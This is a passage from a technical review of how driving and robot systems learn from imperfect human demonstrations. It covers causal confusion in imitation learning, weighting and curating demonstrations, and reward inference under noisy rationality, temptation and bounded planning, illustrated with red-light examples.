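Justified deviations are usually rare, but a policy that copies the most common action in each situation can still learn them. Suppose a log contains 1,000 waits at red lights in a town where drivers may cross the line to let an ambulance through (these figures are also invented). In five of them, an ambulance is behind the driver with its siren on, and in four of those five the driver edges forward. If the log records the siren, edging forward is the most common action when an ambulance is waiting, and the policy learns the exception.

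If the log contains only video from a forward-facing camera, the 1,000 waits look alike, and the four drivers who made way for an ambulance look the same as drivers whose foot slipped off the brake. Edging forward has a probability of 0.4 percent. A policy that always takes the most common action will never make way, while one that samples will edge forward about once in 250 waits, whether or not there is an ambulance.

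A neural network may also learn to rely on some other cue that happens to accompany the action. For example, the cars in the next lane may have been pulling aside in all four cases. That cue would substitute fairly well for the siren, but it would fail when cars pulled aside for a cyclist.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action in the data but did not cause it. In one example, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Since braking lasts for many frames, "brake if the light is on" predicts the recorded actions very well. But on the road, the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake, so a network that follows this rule never starts braking. A network trained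 with the dashboard masked must rely on the view of the road instead, and it drives well.

The car's own past movements can mislead a network in the same way. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in a realistic video game, in which one policy received the car's recent path and another did not. The policy with the path predicted held-out human driving better, but it averaged 2.94 interventions and 6.49 collisions, compared with 1.30 and 3.38 for the policy without it.

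*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the dashboard example in terms of a hidden cause. The hazard on the road makes the driver brake and also turns on the light. An unrecorded siren would have a similar effect, because it makes the driver edge forward, and from then on the car's movement predicts more movement. A network that receives the car's speed but no sound might learn to keep creeping over the line whenever the car is already doing so, instead of learning to make way for an ambulance.

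Engineers can hide a misleading input if they know which one it is. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes how ChauffeurNet, an earlier driving system, randomly dropped the car's past motion during training. Sonmez and colleagues give their planner only the car's current state. De Haan and colleagues proposed a more general method. They trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset either by asking an expert what to do where the subsets disagreed most, or by letting the network act and seeing which subset earned the most reward. Both options require more than recorded demonstrations. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) explains that if a false cue accompanies the true cause everywhere in the training data, no statistic of that data can distinguish them.

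Causal confusion remains an open problem. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that driving systems built on language models perform better, but that it is unclear whether they reason about causes or have found new shortcuts in the language. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

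Guo and colleagues encountered this problem when they added a small network to correct a robot's main model by learning from an operator who took over when the robot went wrong. The camera images showed the operator's reason for intervening, perhaps a plug slightly off-centre, but the small network also received the main model's planned action and learned to respond to that instead. After the researchers removed this input, two hours of human data raised the robot's success at inserting a plug from 10.0 to 53.3 percent. This worked because the images contained the true reason. Removing inputs would not help if the reason were missing from the data, as when a driver responds to a siren that was not recorded.

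### Scoring the demonstrations

Most methods for learning from imperfect people try to estimate how good each demonstration is. The simplest way to use such an estimate is to give each recorded action a weight *w* and maximise

Σ *w* log π(*a* | *s*)

If stopping at the sign has a weight of 1, rolling through 0.5 and driving straight on 0, the 60 drivers who roll through count as 30. The policy then stops 56 percent of the time, which makes stopping its most common action.

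A weight like this can only make an action count for more or less. That is fine for a slip, which should count for nothing. But a developer may want to keep a violation for predicting other drivers while making sure the car never copies it. A single scale of quality cannot express this, because it puts errors and violations together at the bottom. It can express an exception, such as by giving a high score to crossing the line when an ambulance is waiting, but only if it scores each action in its situation rather than whole demonstrations or drivers. Correct scores of this kind would be enough for a developer who only wants a policy that acts well. They are hard to obtain, because the usual signs of quality reveal clumsiness much better than rule-breaking.

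Early methods got their scores from people. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) describes an approach where people label how confident they are in some of the demonstrations, and a program estimates the rest. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) mentions methods where someone ranks demonstrations from worst to best and a program searches for a reward that agrees with the ranking, which may let it surpass the best demonstrator. A person who sees the ambulance can rank the considerate driver above the hurried one, but the ranking does not record why. The person must also rank the hurried driver above or below the inattentive one, although a learner needs different lessons from them.

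Other methods estimate skill from the demonstrations themselves. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), Beliaev, Shih and colleagues assumed that everyone follows the same ideal policy π* to a greater or lesser degree. If there are *k* possible actions, and a person's skill in a situation is ρ, between 0 and 1, then the probability that this person takes action *a* is

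ρ π*(*a* | *s*) + (1 − ρ) / *k*

In the program's model, an expert follows the ideal policy, and someone with no skill picks actions at random. The program looks for the ideal policy and the skill levels that best explain the data. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by an average of 7 percent.

This model would probably reach the wrong conclusion about the stop sign. Suppose each of the 100 drivers passes the sign every day and always does the same thing. If rolling through is the ideal, the model explains 60 drivers perfectly and must treat the other 40 as acting at random. If stopping is the ideal, it explains only 38 perfectly. The first explanation fits better, so the program would classify the drivers who obey the sign as unskilled. Information from other places could change this, but the assumption that departures from the ideal are random fits slips, not habits.

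Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Imitating the Imperfect*. In their model, each person's data is a mixture of good and bad behaviour, and the bad behaviour can have a pattern of its own. People differ only in how much of each they contribute. The program starts with a guess at everyone's skill. It then learns to predict which person produced each action, and gives higher scores to actions typical of skilled people. It re-estimates each person's skill as the share of their actions that score above one half, and repeats the process. This separates the two kinds of behaviour but doesn't show which is good, so an expert has to identify the good one, and a single question can be enough.

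In simulated control tasks, the method performed about as well as methods trained only on good demonstrations, even when every demonstrator behaved well just 5 to 15 percent of the time. This improves on majority voting, because the program could learn to stop if the expert said that stopping was right, even though most drivers roll through.

It would still put the rolling drivers and the inattentive ones into the same bad category. It would also have trouble with drivers making way for the ambulance. If careful and hurried drivers do this equally often, the act can't be used to tell them apart, so Pan and colleagues' formula would give it only the average score.

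Some researchers repair demonstrations instead of discarding them. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) compares each recorded state and action with similar ones, and labels the more typical half clean and the other half noisy. It then trains two networks on the clean half, one to reconstruct a noisy action from the state and the other to reconstruct a noisy state from the action. This outperformed existing methods on simulated robot tasks, where the noise really was random.

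Chen and colleagues recognised that rare actions, such as a robot closing its gripper, can be essential. Their test compares each example with its neighbours, partly to protect such actions. But an action as rare as edging over the line to let an ambulance pass could still look like noise. The repair would then put the car back behind the line in the log, removing the record that the driver had made way.

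### Which defects the scores detect

Two recent tests show how unreliable automatic scores can be. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) simulated a robot arm that picks up an object and carries it to a goal, and deliberately spoiled 40 percent of the demonstrations. In one experiment, the defects were mostly minor, such as trembling or a recording that ended early. In the other, the arm dropped the object on the way. Bedi then used seven quality scores to choose which demonstrations to keep, and trained policies on those.

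| Defect | Success with no filtering | With the best score | With perfect filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trembling, detours and early endings | 55.3% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Dropping the object | 36.0% | 48.0% | 62.7% |

These are averages of only three training runs, and the runs in the first row varied widely. Bedi's explanation is that random trembling cancels out over many demonstrations, while a wrong action at the same stage of the task does not. A smoothness score even tended to rank the demonstrations with the drop above the good ones. Rolling through a stop sign resembles the drop, since many people do it at the same place. It is also smoother than stopping, so a smoothness score might well rank it higher.

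Bedi's defects were artificial, whereas *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used demonstrations from people of differing skill, with 300 successful ones for each task. On one task, a policy trained on the shortest half of the demonstrations succeeded 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.7 percent for a random half and 79.7 percent for all the data. In the main comparisons, no selection method was significantly better than keeping everything, though the researchers could not rule out useful gains.

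Some methods of selecting demonstrations lowered success. When Xu and colleagues kept only a quarter of the demonstrations, success was 62.5 percent with a random quarter and 41.7 percent with a quarter chosen by a score that favoured variety. Of the 75 demonstrations chosen by that score, 51 came from the least skilled people and two from the most skilled. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also reports that intuitive measures of quality can do worse than choosing at random.

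Another score, calculated from the frequencies in the arm's recorded positions, ranked the demonstrations almost exactly by length (a correlation of .999). Finishing quickly may indicate skill among people who all complete the task, but in driving it may indicate hurry, and a developer who kept the quickest trips would be selecting for violations.

Newer robot models keep the poor demonstrations and label them. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a Physical Intelligence model that can fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, and that was trained on demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections. A separate network estimates whether each action made success more or less likely than expected. According to *ExToken* (2026), the model receives this estimate as a yes-or-no label. It can therefore learn what both good and bad actions look like, and its operators can ask for good ones.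 *ALIGN* (2026) describes another system with a similar binary label.

This technique isn't limited to two labels. A developer could in principle use "error", "violation" and "justified deviation", if somebody could supply them. Without them, the label depends on what counts as success. If success means arriving quickly without a crash, rolling through an empty junction will usually be labelled good.

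### A model that represents the light

*RedLight-VLA* (Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of imitation. Most of a driving log shows cars moving at a steady speed, so a network can predict it well without learning much about traffic lights. Hard braking occurs in about 1.5 percent of frames, and starting from rest in about 2.8 percent. The researchers began with a model that takes in video, the car's recent motion and its route, and predicts the path the human driver followed over the next five seconds. They changed its training in two ways.

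One change gives up to 15 times as much weight to moments when the driver braked or accelerated. The other requires the model to output whether a relevant light is red or green, whether there is a stop line and how far away it is. The car's existing perception system supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label them. The part of the model that predicts the path can use the same internal signals that produce these outputs.

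| Measure at traffic lights and stop lines | Original model | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the line on red when the human stayed behind it | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| Nearly stops on green when the human kept going | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Error in speed at the stop line | 0.816 m/s | 0.712 m/s |

The signals alone produced the whole reduction in crossing on red, but they also raised false stops on green to 4.0 percent. These are small changes, and Sai Sudhakar and colleagues report no margins of error. They also tested the model only on recorded drives, where its predictions could not affect what happened next. The average error in predicted position over the first three seconds fell by about 10 percent. It fell just as much away from traffic lights, so most of that gain probably has little to do with representing the light.

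The signals make the model less likely to overlook a red light or rely on a false cue for one. They don't teach the model what to do at a red light, as training on written traffic rules might. The model still learns that from the recorded drivers, and if they often ran a certain light, recognizing it better could help the model copy them more accurately.

The weights do not distinguish good driving from bad either. A driver who sees the light late and brakes hard gets extra weight, and so does one who speeds up by more than 2 metres per second to beat the yellow. The test counts crossing on red only when the human stayed behind the line, so the model could copy every driver in the log who ran a red light without raising the 6.8 percent figure.

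## What reward inference does with mixed demonstrations

Reward inference can correct a driver's errors instead of copying them, but only if the program has a good enough model of how the driver turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't supply that model, so developers have to assume one or learn it using other assumptions.

### Noisy rationality

The most common assumption is noisy rationality, under which people choose better actions more often:

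P(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*))

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is one of the available actions, and P(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the person takes it. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of the action, meaning the total reward expected from taking it now and acting well afterwards. The exponential function exp turns every value into a positive number. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the program divides each of these numbers by their sum to get probabilities that add up to 1.

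The remaining symbol, β, measures how closely the person's choices follow the values. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls it the rationality constant. If β is 0, the person picks actions at random. As β grows, the person comes closer to always picking the best action.

If the only choices are to stop and to go, the formula becomes

β × [*Q*(stop) − *Q*(go)] = ln(P(stop) / P(go))

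where ln is the natural logarithm. A program can estimate the right-hand side by counting, but this gives it only the product on the left. A careless driver who cares a great deal about red lights (low β, large difference in value) may therefore look the same as a careful driver who cares less. If the developer fixes β in advance, every light that the driver overlooks will lower the program's estimate of how much the driver cares.

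The formula treats every departure from the best action as randomness, which β controls. Unless the developer adds something to the model, it treats running a red light as the same kind of noise whether the driver overlooked the light, was in a hurry or was driving an ambulance.

### One driver at 100 red lights

Suppose a driver meets 100 red lights, stops at 90 and goes through 10. The driver does not see four of those 10 lights, is in a hurry at another four, and is making way for an ambulance at the last two.

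| Lights that the program counts | Stops | Goes | Inferred preference for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 10 | ln(90/10) = 2.20 |
| All except the unseen lights | 90 | 6 | ln(90/6) = 2.71 |
| Ordinary conditions only (no unseen lights or ambulances) | 90 | 4 | ln(90/4) = 3.11 |

The "inferred preference" is β times the difference in value. The program should leave out the unseen lights because the driver made no choice there. It should not simply discard the ambulance cases, because the driver did make a choice, and preferred to go. To represent this, the model needs a separate feature, *A*, which is 1 when an ambulance is waiting behind and 0 otherwise:

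preference for stopping = *w*₀ + *w*₁*A*

In ordinary conditions *A* is 0, so *w*₀ is 3.11. For the preference to reverse when an ambulance is waiting, *w*₁ must be below −3.11. Two cases are too few to show how far below, because the driver went both times and the formula gives a preference of ln(0/2), which is minus infinity. The program needs more examples or a prior assumption that extreme preferences are unlikely.

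All three figures in the table are positive, so even the pooled data would teach a machine to stop at ordinary red lights. The size of the preference matters when the machine weighs stopping against something else. Suppose the driver's other choices show that each extra minute of waiting lowers the reward by 0.5 on the same scale. With the pooled figure, the machine would run a red light if it expected to wait more than 4.4 extra minutes. The threshold would be 6.2 minutes with the figure for ordinary conditions.

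Even 3.11 measures only what this driver wants and is not evidence of what the law permits. It is this low because of the four hurried trips. If the developer removed those too, none of the remaining trips would show the driver going in ordinary conditions, and the inferred preference would be infinite. The rule would then come entirely from the developer rather than from the driver's behaviour.

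The calculation also relied on knowing the reason for each of the ten entries, which a log does not record. Researchers have tried to build better models of the planner so that a program can infer some of these reasons.

### False beliefs and failed actions

The driver who misjudged the stopping distance acted sensibly, given a false belief about braking. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for such cases. They keep the noisy-rationality formula but calculate the value of an action from what the person believes it will lead to:

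*Q*(*s*, *a*) = the average of *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′) over the next situations *s*′ that the person expects

*R* is the immediate reward, *V*(*s*′) is the value of the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Standard reward inference uses the same equation but averages over what will really happen.

The method first has people perform tasks with known goals and searches for beliefs that would make their actions sensible. It then uses those beliefs to infer what people want in other tasks. It needs more than one task with a known goal, because if the only task were to reach a certain square, any behaviour would make sense for someone who believed that every action leads there.

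Reddy and colleagues first simulated a user on a small grid whose controls were mixed up, so that "left" might move the user down. Standard reward inference learned the wrong rewards from this user, while a program that first learned the user's beliefs recovered the rewards accurately. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

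Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players often crashed. The program found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower game with weaker forces. It used this to work out where a player expected the craft to go, then chose the thruster that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully at a significantly higher rate. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

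This is good evidence that the assistance worked, but weaker evidence that the program had found the players' real beliefs. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which might make landing easier whatever the player believed. Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference only on simulated users, and their models of belief in continuous tasks had at most seven adjustable numbers.

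A developer could apply the same idea to driving by asking people to stop a simulated car exactly at a line. Because the goal is known, the program could learn how each person misjudges braking and then reinterpret that person's red-light entries. It might do something similar for habitual speeders, who, according to Reason, overestimate their control. But people may not believe the same things about a simulated car as about their own.

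Slips need a different addition, because the person's beliefs and plan may both be correct. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, separate an attempted action from its success:

P(next situation | action) = Σ P(next situation | outcome) × P(outcome | action)

The sum runs over two outcomes, success and failure. The last term represents the person's ability. Without such a term in its model, a robot that sees someone fail to pick up an object may conclude that they did not want it.

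Lee and colleagues had 28 people each work with a robot to collect the items on a shopping list that only the person could see. The person could not pick up the bottles of cleaning agent and the robot could not pick up the sweets. Pairs in which the robot learned about the person's abilities scored significantly higher over the last three of five rounds than pairs with a standard robot. The learning robot was also rewarded for teaching people about its own abilities, though, which may explain some of the gain.

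The robot could observe both what the person attempted and whether the attempt failed, which a driving program would not be able to do. If a driver's foot slips off the brake, a log of pedal positions records only that the driver released the brake.

### Temptation

People also deliberately do things they would rather not do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit.

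They model temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay *d* counts for only

1 / (1 + *kd*)

of its full value, where *k* is a constant that measures impatience. Let *k* be 1 and measure the delay in days. Then 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 3.44 and 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the 100 dollars are available immediately and worth 100, while the 110 dollars are a day away and worth 55. The person now takes the smaller sum.

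Evans and colleagues distinguish "naive" people, who do not foresee such reversals, from "sophisticated" people, who do. In their example, a naive person sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in. A sophisticated person with the same preferences takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program assigns a probability to each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random noise, according to how well it explains the person's route.

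In one test, a person ate at the donut shop twice and once took a longer route to eat at the cafe. The program put the probability that this person preferred the cafe at 59 percent. A program with no model of temptation inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the cafe trip as noise. When the researchers showed the same three outings to 50 people, 54 percent thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was seven points, so the result is compatible with an even split and is weak evidence that most people reason as the program did.

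The researchers' other experiments suggest that knowing someone's earlier choices helps people infer temptation. In one, 120 participants had already seen the person go straight to the cafe on two occasions. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of a later trip. Another group, without this background, more often mentioned a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer donut shop was open, or a simple preference. The program ranked the explanations similarly.

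Running a red light once is therefore weak evidence of temptation. A driver who starts leaving home earlier, or avoids a junction where they have often run the light, resembles the walker who takes the long way round. Such precautions suggest that the driver disapproves of their earlier violations, like the offshore workers who were uncomfortable about breaking rules. The program could then infer a stronger preference for stopping than the driver's conduct at red lights alone implies.

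Assuming the wrong bias can be as misleading as assuming none. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. A model that assumes noisy rationality can't distinguish whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A program that attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

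### Plans that look only a few steps ahead

Suppose a driver follows a queue of cars into a junction, finds no space on the other side, and is still there when the light turns red. The driver meant to cross legally but did not think far enough ahead. Noisy rationality has no natural way to represent this mistake, because it assumes that a person works out the consequences of every action and then chooses an action with some randomness.

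*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models the person as limited in planning. It assumes that a person searches for a plan up to some limit, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again. The limit varies at random, and very short and very long searches are both unlikely. The program keeps many hypotheses about the person's goal and current plan. After each new step, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it, and it extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it.

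They tested the method on a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that each open one door. In one case, a character used its only key on the first of two doors and could no longer reach the blue gem behind the second. The program still correctly inferred that the character wanted the blue gem.

Eight people watched ten such sequences and guessed the goals. The program's probabilities correlated with theirs at .89, compared with .51 for a program that assumed noisy rationality. After a quarter of each route in the maze, the first program's leading guess was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the noisy-rationality program, even though the noisy-rationality program had access to the routes in advance. After three quarters, the noisy-rationality program was slightly ahead, at 80 percent to 74.

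Many of the test routes came from the same planning model that the program assumed, which gave the program an advantage. But it also did fairly well on routes produced by five people, naming the right goal 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent in a puzzle with lettered blocks. In each case the program chose from a short list of goals supplied by the researchers, and nobody can list everything a driver might want.

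*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to allow mistakes in three places. This table adds driving examples to the paper's own.

| What goes wrong | In the puzzles | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Starts to spell "paer" instead of "pear" | Heads for work on a day off |
| The plan | Uses up a key that is needed later | Follows a queue into a junction and gets stuck |
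| The action | Drops a block in the wrong place | Lets a foot slip off the brake |

These correspond fairly well to lapses, mistakes and slips. Someone who believes the fruit is spelled "paer" has made a mistake rather than a lapse. When a character had stacked the letters P, A, E and R, both people and the extended program recognised "pear" as the intended word. A program that assumed noisy rationality favoured "reap", because turning the stack into that word would take fewer moves.

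Across 16 sequences in each puzzle, the extended program's inferences correlated with people's at .87 in one puzzle and .86 in the other. Simpler models sometimes did slightly better on particular kinds of error. Noisy rationality, for instance, did well on planning errors in the block puzzle, perhaps because the character had to undo only one or two moves. It did much worse when a planning error had lasting consequences.

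Alanqary and colleagues also asked participants whether they had seen a mistake. People noticed 81 percent of the errors in the maze and 70 percent in the block puzzle, but they accurately identified action errors only 20 percent of the time. They could often infer what a character was trying to do without being able to explain what had gone wrong. A developer who pays people to label driving errors by type may therefore get unreliable labels, even from people who understand the drivers' aims.

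No rule prohibited any move in the puzzles, so none of them contained a violation. A model of this kind would treat running a red light to save time as a well-executed plan for getting home quickly. It would separate the violation from the errors, but would have no basis for classifying the violation as wrong.

### Learning the biases from data

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to make a model of the planner more realistic. Researchers can add details by hand, as Evans and colleagues did with temptation, or learn the model from data. Shah and colleagues tried learning the model on the small simulated grids described earlier, using a neural network that takes a grid and its rewards as input and outputs a policy.

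When the rewards are known, the program adjusts the network until its policy matches what the demonstrator did. To infer unknown rewards, the program then holds the network fixed and adjusts the rewards until the policy matches. In the main version, the program trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000.

On average, this approach beat assuming noisy rationality, but the results for individual demonstrators are less consistent. The table shows shares of the maximum reward, as before. The column for perfect planning uses an exact calculation, while the other two use the neural network.

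| Demonstrator | Assume perfect planning | Assume noisy rationality | Learn the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to temptation | 96.1% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| Gives in to temptation, with random noise | 47.7% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Overconfident | 97.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% |
| Overconfident, with random noise | 8.7% | 84.1% | 79.2% |

Wrongly assuming that the demonstrator planned perfectly did surprisingly little harm when the demonstrator was biased but consistent. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a biased demonstrator usually still reaches the most rewarding square, so the program can identify that square and send the machine there directly. Adding random noise to the demonstrator's steps ruined this method, because a perfect planner would never take a random step and the program had to infer rewards that didn't exist to explain each one.

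Driving logs contain both consistent biases and random slips, which favours learning the planner. But drivers care about more than reaching one best square. A machine that knows the destination must still decide how much risk to accept on the way, and an overconfident driver's behaviour is a misleading guide to that. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that consistent planning is a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

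### How far a wrong model distorts the reward

No model of a driver will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that they can cause large ones. The result holds for any set of demonstrations in which actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. However small the allowed difference between the program's model and the real person, there is a possible person within that limit for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest it could be.

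The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. Hong and colleagues regard such a coincidence as unlikely in practice, and prove a more encouraging result for better-behaved cases:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*

Here θ\* is the list of numbers that define the person's true reward, θ̃ is the list the program infers, and the left-hand side is the average squared distance between them. *D* measures how much the model's action probabilities differ from the person's, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant *c* is larger when behaviour changes more sharply with the reward. If the inequality holds, improving the model steadily lowers the limit on the error.

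Hong and colleagues' result holds only under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if strengthening a preference makes an action less likely, strengthening it further must never make the action more likely again. Their paper gives a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

The guarantee can also be very loose. When the person has false beliefs about the effects of actions, the limit on *D* contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². When γ is 0.99, a common choice, the factor is 10,000, so even a small false belief could make the limit too high to be useful.

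The experiments were more reassuring than the theorem. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. They started with a model of a nearly perfect player and gradually made it more like the human policy. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model became more human-like, with no sudden failures. But the only unknown in the reward was one number, the position of the landing pad, and a driver's reward would have many more unknowns.

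In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a great deal but leaves the best policy the same, and reversing the signs of tiny rewards hardly changes the numbers but makes the best policy the worst. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also drop Hong and colleagues' assumption that a single reward fits the data best. As in their other work, they conclude that a slightly wrong model of the person can lead to a badly wrong reward.

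Both papers may be right, since Skalse and Abate ask what errors are possible, while Hong and colleagues' experiments show what happened with a few natural biases in small problems. The red-light calculation shows that a plausible person's behavior can cause a large distortion. Suppose a very conscientious driver would knowingly run only one red light in 10,000, but overlooks one in 100 (these figures are also invented). The driver's true preference for stopping is ln(9,999), or 9.2. A program that treats the overlooked lights as choices will mostly measure the driver's attention. It will infer a preference of about 4.6, half as strong as the true one, although its model is wrong about only one action in 100.

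### When irrationality helps

Chan and colleagues argue that human irrationality can be useful to a program that models it correctly. In the red-light example, if the driver had stopped at all 100 lights, a program that assumed perfect rationality could conclude only that stopping was better than going, not by how much. Because the driver sometimes goes despite preferring to stop, a program that models this irrationality can use how often it happens to estimate the strength of the preference.

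The paper's example is a driver who looks only a short way ahead. A perfectly rational driver would merge and stay in the lane whether they preferred a high or a low speed, so a program can't infer the preference from this behaviour. A short-sighted driver who prefers a high speed starts to overtake on the right to gain a little ground, while one who prefers a low speed stays in the lane. A program can therefore learn more about the preference from the short-sighted driver, even though that driver makes worse choices.

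To test this more generally, Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments. The program had to identify the true reward among 64 possibilities, and was scored by the probability it gave to the true one. With enough data, seven of the eight kinds made the reward easier to identify than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength. Being too optimistic about outcomes helped most. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

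These results are for the best strength of each bias. Many other strengths, particularly extreme ones, made inference harder. The program was also given the exact type and strength of the simulated person's bias. When it wrongly modelled the person as noisily rational, inference was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial probabilities for the possible rewards. A program given the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that modelled the person as noisily rational, so an approximate model may be enough.

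Chan and colleagues did not test this on real people, because nobody has an independent record of what people want, so there was nothing to check the inferred reward against. If researchers asked people for their true preferences, the answers might also be biased.

A deviation also helps only if it depends on what the person wants. A short-sighted driver's overtaking depends on what the driver wants, and so does running a light when late. Overlooking a light does not, unless drivers who care more also watch more carefully. Inattention would then be weak evidence of what they want, but a program would need to know how closely caring and watching are related.

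## Evidence and rules that help to separate them

Imitation and reward inference both work poorly when a log contains only the driver's actions, so it helps to add other evidence about the driver and about the norm. For example, where the driver was looking can show whether they meant to enter on red, and how other people reacted can show whether entering was acceptable.

### Signs that an act was unintended

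| Evidence | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The driver brakes hard just after crossing the line | A slip or lapse that the driver has noticed | A hurried driver also brakes hard on seeing another car |
| The driver never looked at the light | A lapse | People can look straight at a light without registering it, or notice it from the corner of an eye |
| The driver looks startled when someone honks | An error | The other car may have been the surprise, rather than the red light |
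| The driver apologises | An error or a regretted violation, rather than a deviation the driver thinks justified | People also apologise to avoid a quarrel |
| The driver stops running the light once it has a camera | A violation | Cameras also make people pay more attention |

The driver who misjudged the stopping distance is hard to identify from any of this evidence, because mistakes seldom prompt a sudden correction. Late braking therefore separates slips and lapses from everything else, including mistakes, so it doesn't separate all errors from violations. Most of this evidence also doesn't distinguish the hurried driver from the one who made way for the ambulance.

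### Where the driver was looking

An eye tracker could help distinguish the inattentive driver from the other three. It might also reveal why a driver edged over the line, since one who kept glancing in the mirror beforehand had probably noticed something behind.

Research on imitation learning has used gaze for a different purpose, which is to reduce causal confusion. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people's eyes as they drove in a simulator, collecting 20 demonstrations of each of ten tasks. For every image they made a mask that was bright where the driver looked at about that time and dark elsewhere. They then trained a network to minimise

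imitation error + λ × gaze error

The gaze error is the difference between the mask and a map of where in the image the network responds most strongly. λ sets how much this error counts. The trained network needs no eye tracker. It scored 8.2 percent higher than behavioural cloning on familiar routes and 8.5 percent higher on new ones.

The benefit varies a good deal between experiments. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) reports that an earlier gaze method improved on behavioural cloning by 571 percent when a video game's screen showed the player's previous action as a false cue. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried that method on 15 games with the same kind of cue and found an average gain of 0.8 percent, compared with 27.1 percent for their own method.

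They discarded every episode in which the person was distracted or performed poorly, so their results do not show whether gaze can reveal that a driver missed a light. Their method would probably handle such a driver badly, because it would train the network to ignore the light too. A developer would do better to compare the driver's gaze with the position of the light and leave out the lights the driver never looked at, as in the earlier example of 100 red lights.

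### Responses to cameras

If drivers run fewer red lights when fines become more likely, at least some of the earlier violations were probably deliberate, because a driver who doesn't see a light cannot consider the fine for running it.

Retting, Ferguson and Farmer (2008), in *Reducing red light running through longer yellow signal timing*, studied six approaches to two junctions in Philadelphia. Engineers first lengthened the yellow light by about a second, and violations fell by 36 percent. Several months later the city introduced cameras, and the remaining violations fell by 96 percent. Of every 100 original violations, 36 disappeared with the longer yellow, about 61 disappeared with the cameras, and about 3 remained.

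These figures don't reliably show the shares of misjudging, hurried and inattentive drivers, because a longer yellow also lets some hurried drivers through legally, and a camera may make inattentive drivers watch the lights. Philadelphia's result is also unusually large. Government Technology cites a review of international studies in which cameras generally reduced red-light violations by about 40 to 50 percent.

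The figure of 3 in 100 is far below the share of drivers in the earlier crash study who had not seen the signal, but such drivers are probably overrepresented among crashes.

Speed cameras provide evidence from many more places. Ontario's ban on cities operating them took effect on 14 November 2025, and the City of Toronto's *Safety Impacts of Cancellation of the ASE Program* (2026) compares speeds at 104 sites before and after the ban.

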